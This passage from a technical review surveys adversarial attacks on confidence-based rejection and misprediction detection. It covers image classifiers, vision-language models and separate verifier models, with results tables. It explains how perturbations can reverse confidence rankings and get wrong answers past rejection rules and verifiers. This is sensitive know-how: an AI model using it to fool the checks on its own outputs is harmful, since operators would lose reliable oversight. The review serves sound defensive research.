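The theorem extends this to an imperfect estimate. Suppose A is within ξ/2 of A* at both inputs, where 0 ≤ ξ < 1, and both confidences exceed 1/(2 − ξ). Then R is above 1/2 for the right prediction and below 1/2 for the wrong one.

For the right prediction, A is at least 1 − ξ/2, so R = cA > (1 − ξ/2) / (2 − ξ) = 1/2. For the wrong one, the true confidence cA* is at most 1 − c, so R ≤ 1 − c + cξ/2 = 1 − c(1 − ξ/2). Since c(1 − ξ/2) is above 1/2, R is below 1/2. Pang and colleagues prove the same result when A is off by at most a factor of 2/(2 − ξ).

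With ξ = 0.4, for example, A may be off by up to 0.2 and the confidence must exceed 0.625. At a confidence of 0.7, a correct prediction has an R of at least 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, while a wrong one has an R of at most 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44.

The theorem's weak point is its condition on A. An attacker can look for an image on which both the predicted label and the learned factor are wrong, and the theorem doesn't exclude such images. A deployed system can't check the condition, because computing A* requires the correct label. A factor that is always 1/2 satisfies the error bound only with ξ = 1, and the theorem would then require a confidence above 1, which is impossible.

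Pang and colleagues estimate how often the condition holds by treating the task as classification. Getting A within 0.05 of its target is like choosing among 20 intervals, so they expect success on 70% to 90% of CIFAR test images, which is between typical accuracies for classification with 100 and 10 classes. The number of classes is a crude guide to difficulty, and the estimate doesn't cover the worst perturbation of each image. They state in their conclusion that the guarantee holds for only some inputs, about 50% of adversarial points in one experiment.

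### Gains on an adversarially trained classifier

In the main comparison, Pang and colleagues used R alone, without the confidence threshold that the theorem requires, so the guarantee doesn't cover these results. The attack was 100-step PGD at 8/255 with ten restarts, and it targeted only the classifier. The accuracies are for accepted CIFAR-10 predictions.

| Score | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, PGD | AUROC, PGD |
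|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis-type, one covariance for all classes | 82.35% | 52.67% | 0.461 |
| Kernel density | 82.59% | 53.12% | 0.588 |
| Mahalanobis-type, one covariance per class | 84.51% | 53.88% | 0.589 |
| LID | 84.02% | 54.92% | 0.660 |
| Confidence | 86.52% | 57.30% | 0.768 |
| Rectified confidence | 86.91% | 58.21% | 0.776 |

The learned score raises accuracy under attack by 0.91 points, which closes only about 3% of the gap between confidence and true confidence in the earlier test. The multiplication does help. Under a ten-step attack, the product gave 58.39%, compared with 56.97% for A alone.

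All four feature-based scores do worse than plain confidence. Pang and colleagues attribute this to adversarial training, which leaves the features more irregularly distributed than these scores assume. The task probably contributes too, because every image in the PGD columns is perturbed, so a score that responds to tampering doesn't separate correct predictions from wrong ones.

They also report a much higher accuracy after rejection, 84.32%, under AutoAttack, which returns the original image whenever it fails to change the label. The correct predictions in that test are therefore on untouched images and most of the wrong ones are on perturbed images, which makes the two easier to separate. The 58.21% is a better guide to performance when every image is perturbed.

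Pang and colleagues tested detector-aware attacks using five objectives that combined fooling the classifier with raising the rejection score. Plain confidence on the same kind of network gave accuracies between 52.19% and 56.73%, depending on the objective, and they found that rectified confidence did better for every objective.

A second test measured the smallest change that both fooled the classifier and gave the image a score above the median for training images. For rectified confidence, the L-infinity change was 39/255, up from 15/255 for fooling the classifier alone. Beating the median is much harder than passing a threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions, so an attacker in practice would need a smaller change.

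### Teaching the classifier to be unsure

*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) keeps ordinary confidence as the rejection score but changes what the classifier learns. Standard adversarial training teaches the classifier to be highly confident in the correct label everywhere within the perturbation budget. Stutz et al. suspect that this behaviour doesn't extend sensibly to larger or different perturbations, so they instead train the classifier to lower its confidence as the perturbation grows.

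At each step, the trainer leaves half of the images clean and perturbs the rest to maximise confidence in any wrong class. The training target for a perturbed image is a blend of the correct label, with weight λ, and equal probabilities for all K classes:

λ = (1 − size of the perturbation / ε)^10

With ten classes, a perturbation at a tenth of the budget gives λ = 0.35 and a target of 0.41 for the correct label. At half the budget, λ is 0.001 and the target is about 0.1 for every class. The classifier therefore learns to assign nearly equal probabilities to all classes well before the perturbation reaches the limit.

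The table shows error rates among accepted predictions, with the threshold set to reject at most 1% of correct predictions on clean images. For each image, Stutz and colleagues counted the worst result over up to seven attacks, including some that maximised confidence. "Standard" is adversarial training on half clean and half perturbed images, and "calibrated" is their method.

| Attack | SVHN, standard | SVHN, calibrated | SVHN, Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, calibrated | CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis |
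|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 2.1% | 2.2% | 15.5% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| L-infinity 0.03, used in training | 56.0% | 39.1% | 73.0% | 62.7% | 68.4% | 94.1% |
| L-infinity 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% | 79.5% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 95.3% |
| L2, 2.0 | 99.4% | 29.0% | 78.1% | 98.4% | 52.2% | 90.6% |

Compared with standard adversarial training, the calibrated classifier performs much better against L2 attacks, which it was not trained on, and keeps more of its accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, however, it performs worse against the attack used in training.

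The calibrated classifier is also hard to test. On SVHN, its error rate was 23.6% under the best single run of an attack and 39.1% under all the runs together, compared with 52.1% and 56.0% for standard training. Stutz and colleagues take the wider gap as a sign that the calibrated classifier is harder to break, but it also suggests that a better attack could find more errors. Pang and colleagues later tried an attack that targets each wrong class in turn. It reduced the calibrated classifier's accuracy on accepted CIFAR-10 predictions to 34.21%, from 51.68% under PGD. With rectified confidence on an adversarially trained network, accuracy fell from 58.21% to 56.18%.

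### What a rejection costs

Calibrated training conflicts with the argument for rejecting only errors, because it teaches the classifier to reject perturbed images that it could have labelled correctly. The usual measures miss this problem because they count the rejection of any perturbed image as a success. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) reports that the calibrated classifier rejected 99.3% of MNIST test digits under some perturbation no larger than 0.02, a twentieth of the budget in that test. An attacker could therefore shut down a service with changes too small to threaten the classifier's accuracy.

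*ATRO* (2020), an early method of adversarial training with rejection, already penalized rejection. It assigns a loss of 1 to an error and c to a rejection, so in a two-class task rejection is only useful if c is below 1/2. Chen and colleagues let the rejection penalty depend on the size of the perturbation. The penalty is 1 for a clean image and cannot increase as the perturbation grows. With the penalty (1 − r/ε)², for example, rejecting an image perturbed by a quarter of the budget ε adds a loss of 0.56, and rejecting one at the full budget adds none. The attacker chooses whichever gives the larger loss, an accepted error with a loss of 1 or the rejection with the highest penalty. The *total robust loss* is the average of this worst-case loss over all images.

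Their own method makes Tramèr's conversion of a classifier into a detector practical by replacing the exhaustive search for a differently labelled image with a short PGD search, which covers a radius of about 1.4/255 on CIFAR-10. Suppose an attacker can perturb an image by up to 8, a clean image lies 6 from the decision boundary, and the system rejects everything within 2 of the boundary. A perturbation of up to 4 leaves the image at least 2 from the boundary, so the system still labels it correctly. A larger one can carry the image at most 2 past the boundary, so the system may reject it but won't mislabel it.

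Chen and colleagues tested each system with attacks aimed at its rejection rule. The table gives the total robust loss on CIFAR-10, where lower is better. In the middle column, rejecting an image perturbed by up to a tenth of the budget counts as an error.

| System | 8/255, rejecting perturbed images is free | 8/255, small perturbations must pass | 16/255, rejecting is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, confidence | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.895 |
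| Adversarial training, rectified confidence | 0.512 | 0.513 | 0.887 |
| Confidence-calibrated training | 0.723 | 1.000 | 0.912 |
| Adversarial training, consistency search | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.829 |

Calibrated training fails completely when it must accept images with small perturbations. Rectified confidence does slightly worse than plain confidence at the attack budget used in training and slightly better at twice that budget. The differences are 12 and 8 images out of 1,000 attacked, so this test is not good evidence that the learned score helps against an informed attacker. The consistency search helps more but requires ten extra gradient steps per image.

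### Results from 2026

Better robust accuracy does not bring better rejection. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) trained CIFAR classifiers with six existing kinds of adversarial training under the same conditions and compared them with the option to reject predictions. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, three strong methods could accept only 18% to 26% of CIFAR-10 images while keeping at most 5% of accepted predictions wrong.

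Their main measure is AUGRC, which depends on accuracy as well as ranking. The AUROC follows from the published figures, because for an accuracy a,

AUGRC = a(1 − a)(1 − AUROC) + (1 − a)²/2

| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | AUGRC | AUROC worked out from these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 51.6% | 12.3% | 0.975 |
| IKL-AT, a 2024 method | 56.2% | 11.3% | 0.932 |
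| EV-AT, the new method | 55.4% | 10.7% | 0.970 |

IKL-AT is more accurate than standard adversarial training but separates its wrong predictions from its correct ones less well. The AUROCs are probably high because AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to find an adversarial example.

Sournac and colleagues propose EV-AT, which replaces the softmax with a positive number α for each class, representing evidence for that class. Dividing each α by the sum of them all gives the class probabilities. Training penalises changes in log α caused by perturbing the image. If no log α changes by more than 0.1, no probability can change by more than a factor of e^0.2, or about 1.22. This also limits the change in entropy, which is the rejection score. Averaged over four ways of augmenting the training images, and over clean and attacked images, EV-AT had an accuracy of 71.84% and an AUGRC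 of 6.52%, compared with 70.29% and 7.68% for the best existing method. The attacks targeted the label and not the entropy, so these results don't show how well EV-AT would withstand a detector-aware attacker.

*Learning to Verify* includes a detector-aware attacker. Vashagh and Razavi-Far leave an ordinary classifier unchanged and train a copy of it, the verifier, on images that fool the classifier and challenge the verifier. The system accepts a prediction if the verifier gives the predicted label enough probability. The table shows the share of successful detector-aware attacks that the system accepted when it rejected about 5% of clean images.

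| Score and attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, L-infinity 8/255 | 99% | 97% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance, L-infinity 8/255 | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Verifier, L-infinity 8/255 | 57% | 57% | 51% |
| Verifier, L2 3.0 | 96% | 95% | 38% |

The verifier is far better than the fixed scores against L-infinity attacks, but on CIFAR-10 and SVHN it hardly stops L2 attacks with this large budget. Nearly every attack fooled the unprotected classifier, so the system accepted a wrong label for more than half of the attacked CIFAR-10 images. An adversarially trained classifier can do better without rejecting anything. The verifier's advantage is on clean images, where the original classifier keeps its 93% accuracy.

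### When the operator wants to know about failed attacks

An operator may object that rejecting only wrong predictions leaves failed attacks unreported. Pang and colleagues' argument is about which predictions to use, so it doesn't address this objection.

However, the operator can report suspected tampering without rejecting the prediction. If someone perturbs a face photograph and the classifier still identifies the person correctly, the system can use the answer and log the attempt. A false alarm then takes up an investigator's time but doesn't cause the system to discard a correct answer. The objection therefore supports running an adversarial detector alongside the rejection rule, but does little to justify discarding correct predictions.

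Rejection can also be dangerous. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, point out that a car that discards an altered stop sign won't stop, while one that stops whenever it detects an attack may do so in the wrong place. They try to recover the original label by attacking the image again, lowering confidence in the predicted class until the label changes. Their method assumes that every input is an adversarial example. If a detector passes it a failed attack, the second attack replaces a correct label with a wrong one, so the method also depends on knowing whether the prediction was wrong.

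## Perturbations that change confidence and not the answer

An attacker can change the confidence score a system uses to decide which predictions to accept, without changing any predicted label. Confidence roughly tracks how far an image lies from the decision boundary, so the attacker moves correctly classified images towards the boundary and misclassified images away from it. No image crosses the boundary, so accuracy stays the same, but correct predictions now have low confidence and incorrect ones have high confidence.

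When a perturbation changes a model's confidence but not its answer, an adversarial detector should flag the image because someone has altered it, but a misprediction detector should flag it only if the answer was already wrong before the attack.

### Five images

Suppose a classifier that knows only cats and dogs labels five images and gets the fifth wrong.

| Image | Prediction | Confidence before | Confidence after |
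|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| B | Right | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| C | Right | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| D | Right | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| E | Wrong | 0.60 | 0.85 |

Accuracy is 80% before and after the attack. A system that accepts predictions with confidence above 0.75 originally accepts the four correct predictions and rejects the wrong one. After the attack, it accepts only the wrong one. The AUROC of confidence falls from 1 to 0, and the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) rises from 0.04 to 0.46.

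Much smaller changes can do some harm. The attacker would have to push D's confidence from 0.80 to below 0.50 to flip its label, but lowering D to 0.69 and raising E to 0.71 is enough to rank E above D.

### ImageNet classifiers in 2021

In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) tested an attack that changes the confidence of ImageNet classifiers but not their predicted labels. The attack shrinks any perturbation that would change the label. The attacker has to know which predictions are right, or guess using another accurate model.

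The table gives the AURC, multiplied by 1,000, when the attacker has full access to the classifier. Each budget is the most that any colour value can change, on a 0–1 scale. The last two columns give the AURC for a random ranking and for the worst possible ranking, both calculated from the classifier's error rate.

| Classifier and score | No attack | 0.00005 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | Random | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
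| ResNet-50, softmax | 70 | 86 | 269 | 555 | 240 | 582 |
| EfficientNet-B0, softmax | 69 | 81 | 292 | 553 | 223 | 558 |
| Ten ResNet-50s, averaged softmax | 63 | 69 | 134 | 511 | 222 | 556 |
| MobileNetV2, entropy over 30 dropout passes | 95 | 109 | 343 | 623 | 283 | 640 |

At a perturbation budget of 0.0005, about a sixtieth of the usual 8/255, confidence already ranked predictions worse than chance for both single networks, and so did the dropout score. The ensemble did better at that budget but not at 0.005. At 0.005, almost all of the 20% of EfficientNet's predictions with the highest confidence were wrong. At this budget, attacking the ordinary softmax score damaged the dropout score more than attacking the dropout score directly did.

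Results at the smallest budgets overstate the practical danger. An ordinary image file stores each colour value in steps of 1/255, or 0.0039, so saving the image would erase a change of 0.0005. Even at the 0.005 budget, the average change was 0.002 to 0.003, because the attack kept shrinking perturbations that would have flipped a label. Rounding would remove some of those changes as well. Attacks this small therefore suit someone who can set the network's exact input values.

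Galil and El-Yaniv also tested an attacker who could see only the predicted labels and had to compute the perturbations on ten other networks. For EfficientNet-B0, the AURC rose from 69 to 185 at a budget of 0.005 and to 301 at 0.05. At the larger budget, pixel values changed by an average of 0.029, or about seven colour levels, which is large enough that the perturbation would survive saving the image.

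SelectiveNet, a network trained together with its own rejection rule, also failed. In Galil and El-Yaniv's tests on CIFAR-10, the version built on VGG16 accepted 77.8% of images and misclassified 0.67% of those. An attack with a budget of 0.005 raised the error rate at the same coverage to 8.29%. The network mislabelled 6.46% of all images, so accepting every error would have given a rate of 6.46 / 77.8 = 8.30%, which means the attack got nearly all of the errors past the rejection rule.

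### Calibration attacks

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) compared, in *Calibration Attacks*, four ways of changing confidence without changing the label: lowering it everywhere, raising it everywhere, setting it at random, and lowering it on correct predictions while raising it on wrong ones. The last, which they call the maximum miscalibration attack, follows the same rule as Galil and El-Yaniv's. Their main attacker saw only the classifier's output probabilities and could change each colour value by 0.05.

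On CIFAR-100, the maximum miscalibration attack raised the expected calibration error of a ResNet-50 from 0.052 to 0.606. Accuracy stayed at 88%, while average confidence fell from 0.92 to 0.50. Half of the attacks needed no more than about 42 queries.

Lowering confidence took fewer queries than raising it. For images with a confidence near 90%, lowering it by ten points took 8.5 queries on average and raising it by ten took 36.5. On a vision transformer, the averages were 20 and 884. Part of the difference is arithmetic, because with two classes, going from 0.90 to 0.80 changes the predicted class's logit lead by 0.8, while going from 0.90 to 0.99 changes it by 2.4. An attacker therefore needs fewer queries to make a system reject correct answers than to make it accept wrong ones.

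Calibration error is an imperfect measure of the damage here, because misprediction detection depends on the order of the scores. The defence that did best in the tests by Obadinma and colleagues maps low confidences into a higher range. It cut the ResNet-50's calibration error after the attack to 0.218, but it keeps the confidences in nearly the same order, so it can't repair a ranking that the attack has reversed.

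### Whether adversarial training helps

Adversarial training makes a classifier's label harder to flip, so an attacker should also find it harder to move a correctly classified image close to the decision boundary. But ordinary adversarial training doesn't aim to stop an attacker from moving a misclassified image further from the boundary, which raises confidence in the wrong answer without changing the label.

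From an early test, Galil and El-Yaniv concluded that standard adversarial training gives no significant protection. They compared an EfficientNet-B0 trained partly on perturbed images with the ordinary version. At a budget of 0.0005, AURC rose to 145 for the adversarially trained model and 292 for the ordinary one, but at 0.005 it reached 570 and 553. The test is weak because their training method uses perturbed images mainly to improve accuracy on clean ones.

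Obadinma and colleagues attacked three of the most robust CIFAR-100 classifiers then on the RobustBench leaderboard. After the attack, the classifiers' calibration error was between 0.21 and 0.25, far below the ordinary ResNet-50's 0.61. But it was already between 0.14 and 0.19 before the attack, and the classifiers were only 62% to 69% accurate. Training a ResNet-50 on the confidence attacks gave a calibration error of 0.504, worse than the 0.431 from training on ordinary PGD images.

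Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test, on 23 RobustBench classifiers, in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*. They measured the *uncertainty span*, the difference between the highest and lowest entropy that an attacker can reach for an image within the budget. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the average span ranged across models from 0.34 to 0.92, out of a possible 2.30, excluding one model whose result they consider unreliable. On ImageNet at 4/255, it ranged from 1.35 to 2.27, out of a possible 6.91.

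Robust accuracy only roughly predicted the span. A CIFAR-10 classifier with 71% robust accuracy had a span of 0.37. The widest span, 0.92, was for a classifier with 64% robust accuracy, and one with 49% had a slightly narrower span than that.

Ledda and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the two-class case. Adversarial training makes a classifier less confident on clean images, so an attacker who wants very high confidence has to raise it by more. They conclude that existing robust models can serve as the defence, without a special one.

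The measurements don't fully support that conclusion. Even within a narrow span, an attack can change the ranking if the scores start close together. If a correct prediction has an entropy of 0.5 and a wrong one 0.7, raising the first and lowering the second by 0.15 swaps their order. The attack that raised entropy could also change the label, and the comparison included no ordinary classifier to show how much adversarial training had helped.

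Their second test is more relevant to ranking. They perturbed images from ten unfamiliar classes, for which any label is wrong, to lower the entropy of six robust CIFAR-10 classifiers' predictions. For five of the classifiers, the AUROC of entropy for detecting the unfamiliar images fell from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68. For the sixth, it fell from 0.84 to 0.35. Robust training therefore gives partial protection that varies by model.

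### Vision-language models in 2026

The same weakness exists in models that give written answers to questions about images. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (August 2026), Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues attacked four such models, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, on three sets of questions. Each of the 12 combinations of model and question set had 1,000 questions, half of which the model answered correctly. The researchers used a perturbation budget of 8/255, saved the attacked images as ordinary 8-bit files, and kept an image only if the model's answer stayed the same, character for character.

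The seven confidence readouts tested were scores computed from the model's output probabilities or inner layers. They included the probability of the answer, small networks trained to predict errors from the features, and a measure of stability. When the attacker knew which answers were right, the AUROC fell below 0.5 in 83 of the 84 tests. The median AUROC across the readouts was between 0.72 and 0.83 on clean images and at most 0.09 under attack.

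The exception was a readout with an AUROC of 0.52, no better than guessing. It came from a set of yes-or-no questions, where many right and wrong answers are the same word. In the other 83 tests, the attacker could usually move the scores of a right and a wrong answer with the same word far enough to reverse their order. For that readout, the ranges of scores the attacker could reach overlapped in only 36% of such pairs.

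An attacker who didn't know which answers were right had a weaker effect. This attacker assumed that confident answers were right and unconfident ones wrong, then pushed confidence down for the first group and up for the second. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested this on two of the readouts, and the AUROC fell to between 0.26 and 0.46, which is worse than chance. Such an attack has a limit, since perfectly reversing a ranking with an AUROC of 0.80 gives 0.20.

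The researchers also trained error-predicting networks to resist the attack, but these lost accuracy on clean images as they gained robustness. In one case, the version with the lightest training had an AUROC of 0.865 on clean images and 0.061 under attack, while the most robust version had 0.629 on clean images and 0.385 under attack. Results were less uniform for long answers. On two of the four models, the trained networks kept AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.62 under attack, and the researchers could not explain why.

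The attack needs the model's gradients, and perturbations made for one model don't carry over to another. Compressing the image as a low-quality JPEG reduced the range over which the attacker could move the scores by a quarter to two thirds.

### A separate model as the judge

A system could instead use a second, independently trained model to check whether the answer is right. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested 12 pairs, each with an answering model and a verifier.

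| Attacker's access to the verifier | Mean AUROC of the verifier |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.655 |
| None; the attack targets the answering model | 0.571 |
| Sees its yes-or-no decisions | 0.601 |
| Sees its scores | 0.480 |
| Has its gradients | 0.287 |

An attacker without access to the verifier did limited damage to it, whereas the answering model's own confidence had an AUROC of about 0.05 on the same images. An attacker who sees only the verifier's decisions can still use the images made without access, so 0.571 is the better estimate for both the no-access and decision-only rows. Once the attacker has the verifier's scores, the verifier performs no better than chance. The verifiers also performed poorly before any attack.

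These perturbations can severely damage a system that accepts or withholds answers. Khanmohammadi and colleagues set a threshold on a readout that combined several others, so that the system accepted 10% of wrong answers on clean images. In the worst case, the attack made the system accept 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. For one model on the yes-or-no questions, the accuracy of accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2%, while accepting every answer would have given 50%. After adjusting for each model's normal error rate, they found that an attack aimed at the threshold score made the system less accurate than one that accepts every answer in all 12 combinations.

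### Whether an adversarial detector would notice

An adversarial detector could flag these inputs, since all of them are perturbed, but its success against attacks that change the label is weak evidence that it would. Obadinma and colleagues tested this with three detectors on a ResNet-50: LID, the Mahalanobis distance, and SpectralDefense, which looks for unusual frequencies in the image. The table gives AUROCs for ordinary attacks and for the maximum miscalibration attack. Square Attack, unlike PGD, needs only the classifier's outputs.

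| Dataset and detector | Square, label flips | Square, label kept | PGD, label flips | PGD, label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, LID | 0.901 | 0.545 | 0.937 | 0.633 |
| CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis | 0.998 | 0.894 | 0.993 | 0.819 |
| CIFAR-100, SpectralDefense | 1.000 | 0.716 | 1.000 | 0.648 |
| Caltech-101 (objects), LID | 0.702 | 0.586 | 0.848 | 0.539 |
| Caltech-101, Mahalanobis | 0.889 | 0.818 | 0.916 | 0.626 |
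| Caltech-101, SpectralDefense | 0.980 | 0.569 | 0.934 | 0.642 |
| Traffic signs, LID | 0.863 | 0.724 | 0.957 | 0.870 |
| Traffic signs, Mahalanobis | 0.955 | 0.856 | 1.000 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs, SpectralDefense | 0.991 | 0.831 | 0.994 | 0.990 |

Detection was worse in all 18 comparisons, though by very different amounts. SpectralDefense's performance barely changed on traffic signs under PGD but fell from near-perfect to near-chance on Caltech-101 under Square Attack. The Mahalanobis distance held up best on CIFAR-100.

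Detection was even worse for some attacks that only raised confidence. SpectralDefense had an AUROC of 0.523 against Square Attack on CIFAR-100. That figure means little, because the search stopped once confidence passed 99%, and at least half of the images passed that threshold after a single query. Many of them may have barely changed, if at all.

These tests used a budget of 0.05. With a hundredth of that budget, Galil and El-Yaniv's full-access attack made the confidence of single networks rank predictions worse than chance. Smaller perturbations may be harder to detect. *Adversarial Examples Detection beyond Image Space* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that most detectors do poorly on extremely slight perturbations, and uses the classifier's confidence to help detect them. An attacker who raises the confidence of a wrong prediction could remove that clue.

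The Mahalanobis results on CIFAR-100 give some reason for optimism because they fit Lu and colleagues' expectation that attacks distort a network's internal activity even when the label stays the same. But the attacks in the table targeted only the classifier, and one that also targeted the detector could lower these results further.

Common test protocols don't measure this problem. Studies that keep only attacked images whose label changed would discard all five images in the example. Tramèr's robust accuracy with detection doesn't change under the attack either, because it allows a system to reject a perturbed image and already counts a misclassified clean image as a failure. Pang and colleagues' detector-aware tests of rectified confidence also required the attack to fool the classifier.

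Even a perfect adversarial detector would not restore the lost ranking. If it flags all five images, the operator learns that their confidences are unreliable, but not that E is the mistake. Rejecting all five discards four right answers, and accepting all five gives 80% accuracy, the same as having no misprediction detector. Either is better than accepting E alone, and a person could check the flagged images. Rabanser describes an abuse in which the model's owner builds false uncertainty into the model itself. An adversarial detector does not help in that case, because nobody has altered the images.
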